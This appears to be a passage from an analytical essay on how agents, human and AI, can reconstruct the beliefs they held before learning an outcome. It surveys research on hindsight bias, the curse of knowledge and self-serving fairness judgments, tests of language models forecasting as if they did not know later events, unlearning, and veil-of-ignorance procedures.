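Knowing the outcome also distorts people's memory of their own earlier beliefs. Fischhoff describes a study with Ruth Beyth in which people estimated, just before President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, the chances of events such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Two weeks to six months after the trips, they tried to recall their estimates. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed hadn't. A late adopter that wants to return to its earlier beliefs would do better to look for a written record.

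### How large and how reliable the effect is

Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found a small average effect, a correlation of 0.17 between knowing the outcome and judging it likely. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 95 studies and found that people who knew the outcome rated it as more likely than people who didn't, by an average of 0.39 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.42). The two results are similar, since a correlation of 0.17 corresponds to a difference of about 0.35 standard deviations when the two groups are the same size. If judgments follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.39 means that about 65% of people who know the outcome rate it as more likely than the average person who doesn't.

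Both analyses found larger effects for almanac questions, which test general knowledge, so the averages may overstate the effect on judgments about real events. Guilbault and colleagues also found larger effects for neutral outcomes than for good or bad ones. Being strong is presumably a good outcome for the neighbour, so the bias in judging it could be smaller than average.

Attempts to replicate Fischhoff's second experiment have had mixed results. Chen, Kwan and colleagues (*Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, 2021) repeated it with 890 people and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda, Fatori and Batistuzzo (*Hindsight Bias*, 2025) repeated it with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference between the groups. When they pooled all their comparisons, the estimated effect was only 0.12. Pinto's 2024 replication also failed, but it may not be independent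 of theirs, because both included depressive symptoms and describe their main result in almost the same words.

The Brazilian result gives reason to doubt that asking people to ignore an outcome always produces a large error, but the evidence for hindsight bias is much broader than this one experiment. Bernstein et al. (2016), in *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight Bias*, report that it occurs in children, adults and elderly people, and with sights, sounds and tastes as well as questions about facts and events.

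### Why people can't set the outcome aside

Learning the outcome may overwrite the memory of an earlier judgment, but this can't explain Fischhoff's second experiment, because the students had never judged the events without knowing an outcome. People who did make an earlier judgment may go wrong mainly when they have forgotten it and try to reconstruct it. Gross and Bayen (2017) write that this reconstruction bias plays the more prominent role.

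Another explanation is anchoring. People may start from a probability of 100%, because the outcome happened, and then adjust downwards too little. Fischhoff also suggests that people fit the outcome into a causal story. He compares this to solving a maze backwards, which can hide the places where someone starting at the entrance might have got lost.

Fischhoff's participants also rated how relevant each fact in the passage was to the outcome, on a scale of 1 to 7. One fact was that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Readers who believed that the British had won rated it 5.78 on average, compared with 4.11 among those who believed that the Gurkhas had won and 4.28 among those who knew no outcome. Anchoring on 100% doesn't explain this difference in relevance, though it might explain a high probability estimate. Ratings shifted in much the same way among people who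 were trying to ignore the outcome.

Anchoring alone also can't easily explain a 2023 experiment that Kreis, Hermann and colleagues (2025) describe in *Hindsight bias through knowledge updating*. People estimated values for some objects, then learned the true values of other objects in the same domain. They later remembered their original estimates as closer to the truth than they had been, although nobody had told them those answers. They also got better at estimating new objects, which suggests that the bias is partly a side effect of learning about the domain.

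If so, a neighbour that manages to ignore its own strength could still overestimate how predictable its rise was, because of what it has learned over the years about how people become strong.

Hindsight bias may come mainly from how people think rather than from wanting a particular answer. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham found an asymmetry in the bias that points to this explanation. An agent can therefore end up with a convenient prior without having chosen it for its convenience.

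### The curse of knowledge

A late adopter could treat its less informed self as another person and ask what that person would believe. Economic models usually assume people can do this accurately. Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber tested this assumption with money at stake in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings* (1989).

Fifty-one business students first predicted the 1980 earnings of eight real companies, using reports written at the start of that year. Other students saw the same reports with the actual earnings filled in, and traded assets whose payout was the first group's average prediction. To price an asset correctly, a trader had to ignore the actual earnings and work out what the first group had expected. Traders also wrote down their estimates of that average and earned money for accurate ones.

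The researchers measured the error with a simple formula. If b is the degree of bias,

estimate of the uninformed forecast = b × informed forecast + (1 − b) × actual uninformed forecast.

Suppose the first group expected a company to earn $3.00 a share and it actually earned $4.00. Someone who sets the actual figure aside completely answers $3.00, so b is 0. Someone who assumes everyone knew the actual figure answers $4.00, so b is 1. An answer of $3.50 means b is 0.5.

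Prices and estimates both fell between the two extremes. For comparison, 32 other students made the same estimates without trading and earned $1 for each one within 10% of the correct answer. Thirteen of them also learned the correct answer after each estimate, but this didn't reduce their bias. Trading reduced bias to about half that of the students who only made estimates. The less biased traders seemed to know they were less biased and were slightly more active, which may have moved prices in the right direction.

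A causal story can make an outcome seem more foreseeable than it was. Diamond Shamrock earned $3.37 a share in 1979, and its report mentioned that an acquisition had reduced that figure by about 30 cents. Someone who knows that the company earned $3.66 in 1980 may think any careful reader would have added the 30 cents back and predicted about $3.67. But Camerer and colleagues point out that the 30 cents stands out only because it explains a result that person already knows.

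A late adopter has no market to correct its estimate of its earlier beliefs, and usually no uninformed group to check against. It may also have less reason to look for the error, since traders in Camerer and colleagues' experiment lost money through the curse of knowledge, whereas the strong neighbour saves food by overestimating k.

### A flood and an invention

Courts often have to judge what was foreseeable when they already know what happened. In a negligence case, they should consider only what the defendant could have known before the accident. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, asked 76 Stanford students to judge whether a city should pay someone to operate a drawbridge in winter. The operator would cost $100,000 a year and could prevent a flood that would cause $1 million of damage, so hiring the operator was worthwhile if the yearly chance of the flood was above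 10%.

One group heard the evidence at a planning meeting before any flood. Two other groups heard almost the same evidence at a trial, after the city had decided not to hire an operator and a flood had damaged a bakery. The judge told both trial groups to use only the information available when the city made its decision. The judge also warned one of these groups about hindsight and asked its members to think of ways events could have turned out differently.

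| Group | Share who thought the city should hire, or should have hired, the operator |
|---|---|
| Before the flood | 24% |
| After the flood | 57.7% |
| After the flood, with the warning | 56.0% |

The difference between the meeting and the trials is larger than the averages in the meta-analyses might suggest. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham estimated that hindsight bias changes the decisions of at most 7% to 27% of people, depending on the situation. Here the difference was more than 30 percentage points. Many participants put the chance of a flood close to the 10% threshold (14 chose 5% and 11 chose 15%), so a modest increase in their estimates could change many decisions.

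Hindsight may not account for the whole difference. Trials, unlike planning meetings, are about blame, and the researchers didn't tell the trial groups who had the burden of proof. Among participants who favoured the operator, the average estimated chance of a flood was about 16% before the flood and 18% after it, not a significant difference. Some participants may have first decided whether the city was liable and then chosen a probability to match, which would be close to picking a prior for the result it gives. Kamin and Rachlinski think it more likely that people first judged whether the chance was above 10%, then picked a number near that threshold.

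Patent law requires an even harder reconstruction. As Mandel explains in *A Nonobvious Comparison*, an invention qualifies for a US patent only if it wouldn't have been obvious to a person of ordinary skill in the field before the inventor applied. A judge or juror therefore has to set aside what they know about the invention and also imagine having someone else's training.

Mandel tested this in studies with mock jurors. Some learned only about a technical problem and the existing technology, while others also learned what the inventor had come up with. In one scenario from the second study, 49% of those who hadn't seen the invention thought a solution was obvious, compared with 85% of those who had, according to 271 Patent Blog (2006). In the earlier study, people who called an invention obvious after seeing it were also more confident than those who said so without seeing it, according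 to 271 Patent Blog's *Should Obviousness in Patent Cases be Bifurcated to Avoid Hindsight Bias?* (2006). A late adopter therefore shouldn't take its confidence in a reconstructed prior as a sign that the prior is accurate.

### Remedies

Warning people about hindsight bias does little to reduce it. The judge's warning had no measurable effect in the flood experiment, and Mandel (2006) likewise found in *Patently Non-Obvious* that explicit warnings to jurors didn't reduce the bias. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), a retrospective on Fischhoff's paper, concludes that warnings have "no discernible effect", but that helping people reconstruct their past perspective might reduce the bias.

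Encouraging greater effort hasn't worked well either. Kamin and Rachlinski's review of earlier research lists failed attempts to reduce the bias by asking people to try harder, making the task more personally relevant and rewarding unbiased answers. Expertise may help a little. According to 271 Patent Blog's summary of Mandel's work, judges were as prone to the bias as jurors, and patent examiners did only slightly better.

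Considering other outcomes is the most promising technique that someone can use alone. According to Kamin and Rachlinski, earlier studies reduced the bias but did not eliminate it when participants gave reasons why something else might have happened or listed facts that supported other outcomes. In the flood experiment, participants only had to think about alternatives, which may be why the instruction failed. Guilbault and colleagues, however, did not find smaller effects in studies that tried to reduce the bias. Their comparison combined different remedies, so ineffective ones could have masked a useful one.

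A strong neighbour could try this by writing down how it might have become weak before choosing k. That might make the other history seem less far-fetched, but the neighbour still wouldn't know how much weight to give it. Even if it listed ten plausible accidents that would each have left it weak, k would still depend on how likely each one was.

The most effective way to reduce hindsight bias is to keep the outcome from the person making the judgment. Mandel proposes splitting patent trials so that jurors consider the problem and the existing technology before they see the invention. 271 Patent Blog describes starting from the problem as the only approach found to reduce the bias substantially. Splitting the trial doesn't work if a single judge hears the whole case, because the judge will already know about the invention. Kamin and Rachlinski note that splitting a negligence trial is also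 difficult, because jurors can probably tell that there has been an accident. A late adopter working alone has the same problem as the single judge, because it already knows the outcome.

### The effect on a reconstructed prior

These errors would usually lead a late adopter to put too much weight on the actual history. In counterfactual mugging, an agent that has seen tails would set w, the prior weight on heads, too low and too often refuse to pay.

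In the original version, ordinary hindsight bias shouldn't change the choice. Even if it doubled the odds of tails, w would fall only from 1/2 to 1/3, still far above the 1/101 needed for paying to be the better policy. The agent is also unlikely to misjudge a coin it knows is fair. But if Omega offered $150 instead of $10,000, w would have to be above 0.4, and the same error would make the agent refuse.

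The neighbours are more vulnerable because neither has a known chance to rely on. Suppose an unbiased judge would set k at 0.40, and each neighbour overestimates the probability of its own position by 9 percentage points, which is about the average error in Fischhoff's second experiment. The strong neighbour then sets k at 0.49. The weak one puts the probability of being weak at 0.69 instead of 0.60, so it sets k at 0.31. The threshold for sharing was about 0.47, so the strong neighbour decides to keep everything and the weak one thinks the strong one should share. They fail the swap test, and each favours the policy that benefits it, even though both tried to be fair.

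Subtracting the average bias wouldn't reliably fix this. In Fischhoff's first experiment, the average increase for an outcome ranged from 3.6 to 23.4 points. If the strong neighbour starts with a k of 0.55, subtracting 3.6 points gives about 0.51, so the neighbour keeps everything, but subtracting 23.4 gives about 0.32, so it shares. An agent that wants to keep its food could choose the smaller correction.

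Hindsight might also distort r, the chance that the other neighbour would have shared if it had been the strong one. The changes in the relevance ratings suggest that the strong neighbour will reinterpret the past as well as overestimate k. It could come to believe that it succeeded because it was cautious, and that its neighbour's recklessness would have prevented any sharing. But people in these experiments judged the likelihood of events, not how someone else would have behaved if events had gone differently, so the results don't show which way r would move.

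They also tested people, so they don't establish whether language models make the same errors. An ideal reasoner wouldn't confuse what it knows now with what it would have known before, so its b in Camerer and colleagues' formula would be 0. But the formula needs an uninformed forecast as a target, and the experiments had one because 51 students had made real predictions without seeing the answer. The strong neighbour may have no such forecast, from itself or anyone else. Even with perfect control over what it takes into account, it would still have to choose between a k of 1/2 and a k of 1/50.

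## Whether language models can reason as if they did not know

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have a problem much like the late adopter's. A model learns from text written up to some date, its training cutoff. Researchers would like to test its forecasting on past events instead of waiting years for new ones. But the model's training text may already describe what happened, so they tell the model to answer as if it were still some earlier date.

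Nearly all the experiments on this use forecasts or factual questions. None has a model choose a policy from a reconstructed prior, so none tests updateless choice. They are still relevant because a model that can't ignore a known outcome when forecasting would probably also struggle to estimate k, the prior probability of its own position, once it knows that position.

### Pretended and real ignorance

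Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, gave nine models 477 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. About 200 resolved before every model's training cutoff, so every model had probably read the answers, and the rest resolved after every cutoff. The researchers told the models to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023, a date before any of the questions resolved. They scored each forecast by its squared error, so lower is better and always saying 50% scores 0.25.

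If the models could set the answers aside, they should do about equally well on both sets of questions. Without the instruction they did much better on the earlier set, and the instruction closed only 48% of the gap. It closed 91% for business questions but 33% for politics and geopolitics, perhaps because elections and wars get so much coverage.

Human forecasters on Metaculus scored 0.232 on the earlier set and 0.243 on the later one, which suggests that the later questions weren't harder. But the humans made these predictions within two weeks of each question opening, while a model that followed the instruction perfectly would always be forecasting from January 2023. The later questions would therefore be harder for the model even if it ignored every answer.

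Comparing two models on the same questions avoids this difficulty. On questions that resolved in late 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, but only DeepSeek-V3.2 could have had the answers in its training data. The two models did about equally well on questions whose answers could not have been in either model's training data.

Even this gap may not come from remembered answers. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, tested five leading models only on questions that resolved after their cutoffs. Four of them did significantly better on the older questions, even though they couldn't have memorised the answers. A model's training legitimately gives it more information about the period around its cutoff, and Zhang and Stadie prove that forecasts and outcomes alone aren't enough to distinguish this advantage from remembered answers. When they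 added outside comparisons, they found a clear sign of leaked answers in only one model, GPT-5.5. The distinction matters less for a late adopter, though, because the instruction ruled out recent background as well as the answers. Either way, DeepSeek-V3.2 seems to have used something it was supposed to ignore.

Some individual answers almost certainly draw on memory of the outcome. When asked whether any new country would join NATO in 2023, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a probability of 100% and cited the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments' ratifications. When asked whether a country would sign the Artemis Accords, an agreement on space exploration, in June 2025, it had no outcome to recall and gave 67%, based on the usual rate of signings.

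### Forgetting a fact but not its consequences

*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) compares three kinds of forgetting in GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1. Forgetting counts as successful if the instruction moves the model's answer towards the one that fits the earlier date.

| What the model has to forget | Example | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The fact in question | Who is the US president, as of 2022? | 82.5% |
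| A newer meaning of a word | What does "TikTok" mean, as of 2010? | 70.0% |
| An event that affected the answer | When will Tokyo hold the Olympics, as of 2018? | 19.2% |

In the last example, a model that has really set aside the pandemic should answer 2020, the scheduled year, rather than 2021. Models have a low success rate, and their failure resembles that of the ruler who sets aside the fact that they are powerful but keeps everything they learned from having power.

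Models that reason at length before answering did better on questions of this last kind, with DeepSeek-R1 succeeding about 71% of the time. But Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* that asking GPT-4o to think step by step cut its share of correct answers on such questions from 51% to 25%. They suspect that the step-by-step reasoning led the model to recall later events. Having the model restate its cutoff and then recall relevant facts with their dates raised the share to 66%.

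Newer models may be better at holding knowledge back. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (2026), models speak as characters who haven't heard a conversation or don't understand its language. In most replies, eleven models with downloadable weights used information their character couldn't know, although most of these models could correctly identify what the character had perceived. Most of the six proprietary models kept to what their character knew. However, it is harder to keep knowledge from influencing a probability estimate than to leave it out of a reply.

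### How the answer gets through

An outcome can affect a model's forecast even if the model's explanation doesn't mention it. In Li and colleagues' experiment, 98.8% of the explanations from reasoning models contained no reference to anything after January 2023. Yet the gap between the two sets of questions was larger for these models than for the others, at 0.097 against 0.067. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro estimated from past wars that Russia and Ukraine had a 10–20% chance of reaching a lasting ceasefire by the start of 2024. It then forecast 4%, and there was no ceasefire.

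Zhang and Stadie describe this kind of leak with a simple formula. If s is how far the memory pulls the forecast towards the truth,

forecast = (1 − s) × honest forecast + s × outcome,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose the honest forecast was 40% and the event happened. A pull of one half moves the forecast to 70%, and the squared error falls from 0.36 to 0.09. So half the leaked signal brings three quarters of the benefit of knowing the answer.

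The formula also shows which choices a small leak could change. An agent that has seen Omega's coin land tails should set the prior weight on heads at 1/2, but the leak would make it (1 − s)/2. The agent would still pay unless s was above 98%. But if the strong neighbour's k should be 0.40, the leak raises it to 0.40 + 0.60s. The neighbour shares only if k is below about 0.47, so a leak of just over 12% is enough to make it keep everything.

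Zhang and Stadie estimated the size of the pull by training two copies of a model on separate sets of invented news reports. The sets matched, except that only one gave the outcomes of forecasting questions. The estimated pull was 0.24 when a question's outcome had appeared in one report and 0.42 when it had appeared in 64. These figures come from a single base model, and no one has measured the pull on a number like k.

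Knowledge can also affect which considerations a model mentions. In *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026) split a model's explanation into separate claims, look for claims that depend on later knowledge, and estimate how much each claim contributed to the forecast. This method can catch a reference to a later event, but an old fact can also reveal the outcome. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a search that returned an article on how the Electoral College works. The article contained nothing from after the cutoff, but it was relevant to the search only because of the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.

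The choice of questions can leak the answer. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* describes a hypothetical test, compiled in 2025, that includes a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question could have been settled by 2025 only if the answer was no. The strong neighbour can make a similar inference when someone asks it to share.

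A language model can know something without using it. *Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation* (2026) uses a language model to simulate consumers from economic data with the dates removed. The model could still name the exact month 81% of the time, but two tests found no sign that the simulation's forecasts drew on what it remembered. Researchers could check this because they had the real figures and could see which months the model recalled, but a late adopter has no such figures for k.

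### Asking a copy that hasn't been told

A language model gets some of its knowledge from training, which stores it in the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output), and the rest from the prompt (the text it is given). Removing a fact from the prompt is easy, because anyone can start a fresh copy of the model and leave the fact out.

In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) tested whether GPT-4.1 and a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, could decide as if they didn't know a person's race and gender. They compared each model's answers with those of a blind copy, which wasn't given these facts, on 65 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan. Adding race and gender typically changed GPT-4.1's odds of answering yes by a factor of about 47. When they asked it to decide as if it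 didn't know these facts, its odds typically differed from the blind copy's by a factor of about 10,000. The request partly reduced the bias for or against particular groups, but it made individual decisions much less like the blind copy's. Qwen showed the same pattern.

They also tested 60 disputes between the user and someone else, which is closer to the neighbours' case because fairness requires ignoring who is who. Both models tended to side with the user, and asking them to ignore which party was the user didn't fix this. Showing them the verdict of a copy that hadn't been told which party was the user worked better. GPT-4.1 accepted the copy's verdict 83% of the time when it favoured the user and 76% when it didn't.

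The fresh copy is just as capable as the original, but someone has to remove every clue to the excluded information from its prompt. When GPT-4.1 was asked to ignore race and gender and wrote the prompts itself, it left in gendered pronouns a third of the time. In counterfactual mugging, the prompt would have to leave out Omega's request as well as the result of the toss.

### Models that never read the answer

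Knowledge in the weights is much harder to remove, so some researchers train models only on text from before a chosen date. The ChronoGPT series, for example, has one model for each yearly cutoff from 1999 to 2024. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) tests versions of these models by asking who won US presidential elections. The version with a 1999 cutoff got 1992 right and the five later elections wrong. This is encouraging, but *Evaluating LIM Trading Agents* (2026) warns that a model's failure to recall something under one kind of questioning doesn't prove that the information is absent.

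Other models are trained on much older text. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes one trained on 54 billion tokens of historical text (a token is a word or part of a word). *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a larger one trained on 260 billion tokens from before 1931. This larger model can hold a conversation, and after seeing examples it can write very simple programs in Python, a language that didn't exist until decades later. It does worse on standard tests than an identical model trained on the modern web, but leaving out questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halves the difference.

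Even talkie has learned some things about what came later. An earlier version had learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal, and the current one has learned some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such facts can get in through misdated documents, or through modern introductions and footnotes in old books. The developers also used a modern model to judge talkie's answers and help train it to converse, which influenced how it behaves.

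Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Chronologic*, compared talkie with modern models on questions about English-language writing from 1831 to 1930. When models had to write a passage that fitted a particular time and author, GPT-6 Astra scored 71 out of 100 and talkie scored 33. But among models with downloadable weights, talkie was best at giving higher probabilities to authentic answers than to false or anachronistic ones. Underwood and colleagues suggest that convincing imitations of the past may come from models that reflect more rather than models that know less. That may be true of writing, but a late adopter needs probabilities, and writing one plausible answer from 1900 doesn't show that a model can estimate how likely that answer was.

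### Removing knowledge from a trained model

Unlearning is meant to make a model behave as if it had never been trained on certain data. *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Knowledge?* (2025) distinguishes exact from approximate unlearning. Exact unlearning produces a model whose outputs are statistically indistinguishable from those of a model retrained without the data, while approximate unlearning doesn't have to meet this standard. Exact unlearning would show a late adopter what it would have believed if it had never learned E. But retraining a large model is expensive, and someone still has to decide which other data reveal E and must also be removed.

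Many approximate unlearning methods stop a model from producing information without removing it. *QUAIL* (2026) reports that storing a model's weights less precisely, a common way to save memory, can restore 80% or more of what the model had supposedly forgotten. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) shows that further training can also bring the knowledge back quickly after several standard methods. Its own method resists this better but still falls short of retraining. *KUDA* (2026) describes another method whose effects survive compression. Knowledge can therefore stay removed under some conditions, but these tests mostly measure whether a model can still produce the information. Li and colleagues leave open whether unlearning would make a model's forecasts honest.

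*Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026) leaves the model's knowledge in place and tries to cancel its effect. The method prompts the model to recall how a company's shares performed, then subtracts the influence of those memories from the scores that determine the model's answer. This resembles undoing an update by dividing the odds by a recorded factor, because subtracting logarithms is equivalent to dividing. But the method has to estimate the factor, since nobody recorded it.

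### What a stored earlier version can supply

Developers can save a model during training and run it again years later, which nobody can do with a person. If the saved version hasn't learned E, it can supply probabilities for E and for what would follow if E were false, the two things that conditioning on E erases. Unlike a diary, it can also answer questions that nobody thought to ask when it was saved.

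An earlier saved version of the model answers from the beliefs it happened to have, including mistakes that the present model has since corrected. It is usually less capable too, so it may misjudge a bargain that the present model understands. If a fact was in the training data from the start, every saved version able to answer a question may already have learned it.

A saved version also lacks everything the model learned later, not just the fact it needs to set aside. For example, to find out how surprising Mercury's drift would have been given the rest of the physics of 1915, we would want a model trained on general relativity but not on the drift. No cutoff date can produce one, because astronomers knew about the drift before general relativity existed. A model with a 1913 cutoff would have learned about the drift but not the theory.

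An AI in the strong neighbour's place could have the same difficulty. A version saved before it learned that it was strong may also contain little information about how anyone becomes strong, and may never have represented the question of its own strength. If asked for k, that version will probably still produce a number, but the number could depend on whether the prompt mentions two neighbours or a district of fifty households.

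## Procedures for keeping one's actual position out of the choice

People's ideas of what is fair tend to depend on which side they are on. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) describes an experiment by Messick and Sentis in which one person had worked 7 hours and earned $25, and another had worked 10 hours. On average, participants who imagined they had worked the 10 hours thought $35.24 was fair pay for that work, while those who imagined the other person had done it thought $30.29 was fair.

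A late adopter could try to keep its actual position from influencing its choice of prior by using a procedure instead of its own judgment. It could settle on a method in advance, look up what it used to think, ask someone who doesn't know its position, average many candidate priors, or imagine its possible selves making a bargain. Each removes some bias but has a step where the agent's knowledge can still affect the result.

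### Settling the method in advance

An agent can write down how it will choose its priors before it knows which answer would suit it. For example, it might decide to count every household in the district whenever it needs the odds of being in some position.

The same three researchers and Colin Camerer tested how much the order matters in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995). Pairs of students read 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case in which a motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000. A judge who had read the same material awarded $30,560, but the students didn't know this. Each student guessed the award and named a settlement that a neutral person would consider fair. The pair then had 30 minutes to negotiate, and their legal fees grew every five minutes. If they failed to agree, the judge's award applied.

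Some students learned whether they were the plaintiff or the defendant before reading the testimony, while the others learned this only after reading it and making both judgments. Plaintiffs and defendants who had known their side from the start disagreed more and were less likely to settle. The reasoning behind the design, according to Autor (2006) in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, is that people find it easier to read evidence in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate they have already made.

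The size of the effect is uncertain. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory and again found fewer settlements when people knew their side first. But the effect was much smaller, and their Bayesian analysis of the new data favoured no effect. They still consider the replication successful, and found that how participants weighed the legal arguments accounted for the whole difference.

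The bias can appear quickly. In *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, Spamann (2020) had 391 law students act out a Supreme Court hearing of a real insider-trading case, most of them within 40 minutes of learning their randomly assigned roles. Afterwards, about 50% of those who argued for the government predicted it would win, compared with 20% of those who argued against it and 40% of those who played judges.

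A late adopter already knew its side when it read the case. It can choose a method in advance only for facts it hasn't learned yet, and even then it may have to interpret the method later. If the strong neighbour has promised to count households, it still has to decide whether two brothers who share a barn are one household or two, and by then it knows which answer would let it keep its food.

### Using a record

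An agent with a diary, or an AI with a saved earlier version, can use an estimate from before it learned its position. This is safer than recalling an old belief, which may have shifted since. Landeo (2009), in *Tort Reform, Disputes and Belief Formation*, measured the background beliefs of people in a simulated lawsuit before giving them a role, and again after they had committed to a choice. Their beliefs had changed to fit better with the choice, which psychologists call a coherence shift.

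But the agent still decides which entry to use. Suppose the strong neighbour's diary contains three old estimates of k: 0.40, 0.45 and 0.52. With r at 0.9, the neighbour shares if it uses either of the lower estimates and keeps everything if it uses the highest. A rule such as "use the latest entry" would settle the choice only if the neighbour adopted it before reading the entries. An agent that follows its diary only when it likes the number gains nothing from keeping it.

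### Asking someone who doesn't know

A delegate who doesn't know the agent's position doesn't have to set that knowledge aside, and may know more about the world than the agent's earlier self did. *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* discusses withholding information as a remedy for bias in people, institutions and machines. It draws on Rawls's veil of ignorance and on research into why people choose not to know things.

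Someone has to write the description that the delegate works from. If the strong neighbour writes it, the safest version is one that the weak neighbour could have sent word for word. This applies the swap test to the description instead of to k. Such a description is hard to write because it has to mention some households and leave out others.

Professional negotiators seem to have trouble with this kind of choice. Babcock, Wang and Loewenstein surveyed representatives of teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania about which school districts were comparable to their own. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein 1997) presents the survey as evidence of self-serving bias outside the laboratory. Autor points out that the survey wasn't an experiment and that the negotiators may have answered strategically. Either explanation would be a problem for a delegate who relies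 on one side's list of comparable households.

The agent can also keep asking until it gets an answer it likes. Suppose 30% of sensible delegates would set k above the threshold for sharing. If the strong neighbour asks five of them independently, the chance that at least one sets k that high is 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83%. The neighbour can then quote that delegate and truthfully say that the delegate didn't know its position.

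### Averaging many candidates

Averaging limits how much the agent can gain by skewing any one prior. Suppose the strong neighbour has ten candidates for k, all equal to 0.42. Replacing one with 0.9 raises the average only to 0.468, so the neighbour still shares, but replacing two raises it to 0.516, and the neighbour keeps everything.

The neighbour still chooses which candidates to include in the average. So far it has had three figures for k: 0.9 from its prospects at nineteen, 1/2 from counting two neighbours and 1/50 from counting the district. Their average is about 0.473, just below the threshold of about 0.474, so it shares. But it could easily defend leaving out either the 1/50 or the 0.9. If it drops the 1/50 because it decides the whole district is irrelevant, the average rises to 0.7. If it drops the 0.9 because its prospects at nineteen already reflected its family's strength,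 the average falls to 0.26.

Weighting the candidates by plausibility doesn't help much, because the neighbour's strength can influence the weights, as it can in Meacham's formula.

### A bargain between possible selves

Demski has suggested thinking of an updateless agent's prior as the result of a bargain between possibilities, instead of as a fixed set of weights. The weight on each history then depends on the bargain, so even the two outcomes of a fair coin might not get equal weights.

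In Demski's example, an agent has $500, and Omega will ask for $100 five times because of the same coin toss. The heads self and the tails self bargain using John Nash's method, which picks the policy that maximizes the product of their gains over having no deal. Demski assumes that each self would have nothing without a deal.

| Times the agent pays | Money on tails | Money on heads | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
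| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $400 | $10,500 | 4.2 million |
| 2 | $300 | $20,500 | 6.15 million |
| 3 | $200 | $30,500 | 6.1 million |
| 4 | $100 | $40,500 | 4.05 million |
| 5 | $0 | $50,500 | 0 |

An agent that maximises expected money at even odds pays all five times. Under the bargain it pays twice, because each further payment takes a larger share of what the tails self has left. The bargain protects the agent from losing everything in one history for the sake of another, which might make updatelessness more acceptable to someone who dislikes paying Omega forever.

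The result depends on what each self would have without a deal. If the tails self could keep its $500, any payment would leave it worse off, so it would refuse to pay. Demski recognises this problem in the original mugging, where the heads self has nothing to offer in return, and suggests that paying Omega would have to be part of some larger bargain.

The neighbour faces the same difficulty. Suppose its strong self has 100 units of food to divide with its weak self, with a utility of √x for x units. If both would have nothing without a deal, the product of their utilities is highest when each gets 50 units, and nobody needs to estimate k. But if the strong self can keep all 100 units without a deal, it has no reason to agree to one. The neighbour has to choose between these starting points when it already knows which self it is. It also has to argue both sides, though Spamann's students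 were biased after briefly arguing one side.

### Being ignorant and imagining it

Some experiments put people behind a real veil of ignorance. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, recruited 2,508 people for five online studies about harvesting trees. Each participant was in a group of four, in which some positions were much more productive than others, and chose a principle for the group's AI assistant to follow. It could either help the worst-off members or collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping those already in the best positions. Some participants knew their position when they chose and others didn't.

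| Study | Participants | What was different | Effect of not knowing on the odds of choosing to help the worst-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Basic version | Multiplied by 9.3 |
| 2 | 890 | Larger repeat | Multiplied by 2.6 |
| 3 | 891 | Real-time game | Multiplied by 2.2 |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the others were bots | Multiplied by 4.5 |
| 5 | 235 | Principles had the labels "A" and "B" | No significant effect |

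A factor of 2.6 would raise a 50% chance of choosing to help the worst-off to about 72%. The fifth study's result suggests the effect may depend partly on wording, since the other studies described one principle as helping "the players who are most disadvantaged". But that study was also the smallest, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

The participants then moved to new positions, learned what these were and chose again. In the second study, some people who had chosen to help the worst-off would now do better by switching. Among them, 66% of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept their principle, compared with 30% of those who had known their position. Most of the first group therefore acted much as an updateless agent would, keeping a policy they had chosen in ignorance after learning that it was worse for them. The comparison may exaggerate the effect of the veil, since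 many people in the second group had probably chosen the principle because it helped them at the time.

The veil seems to have changed what people cared about more than how they judged probabilities. In the first study, mentioning fairness when explaining a choice accounted for 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while attitude to risk accounted for 6.5%. Participants wrote their explanations after choosing, so some may have been justifications. The researchers told PsyPost, in *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance* (2023), that they had tested only a harvesting task and that results might differ in other regions and cultures.

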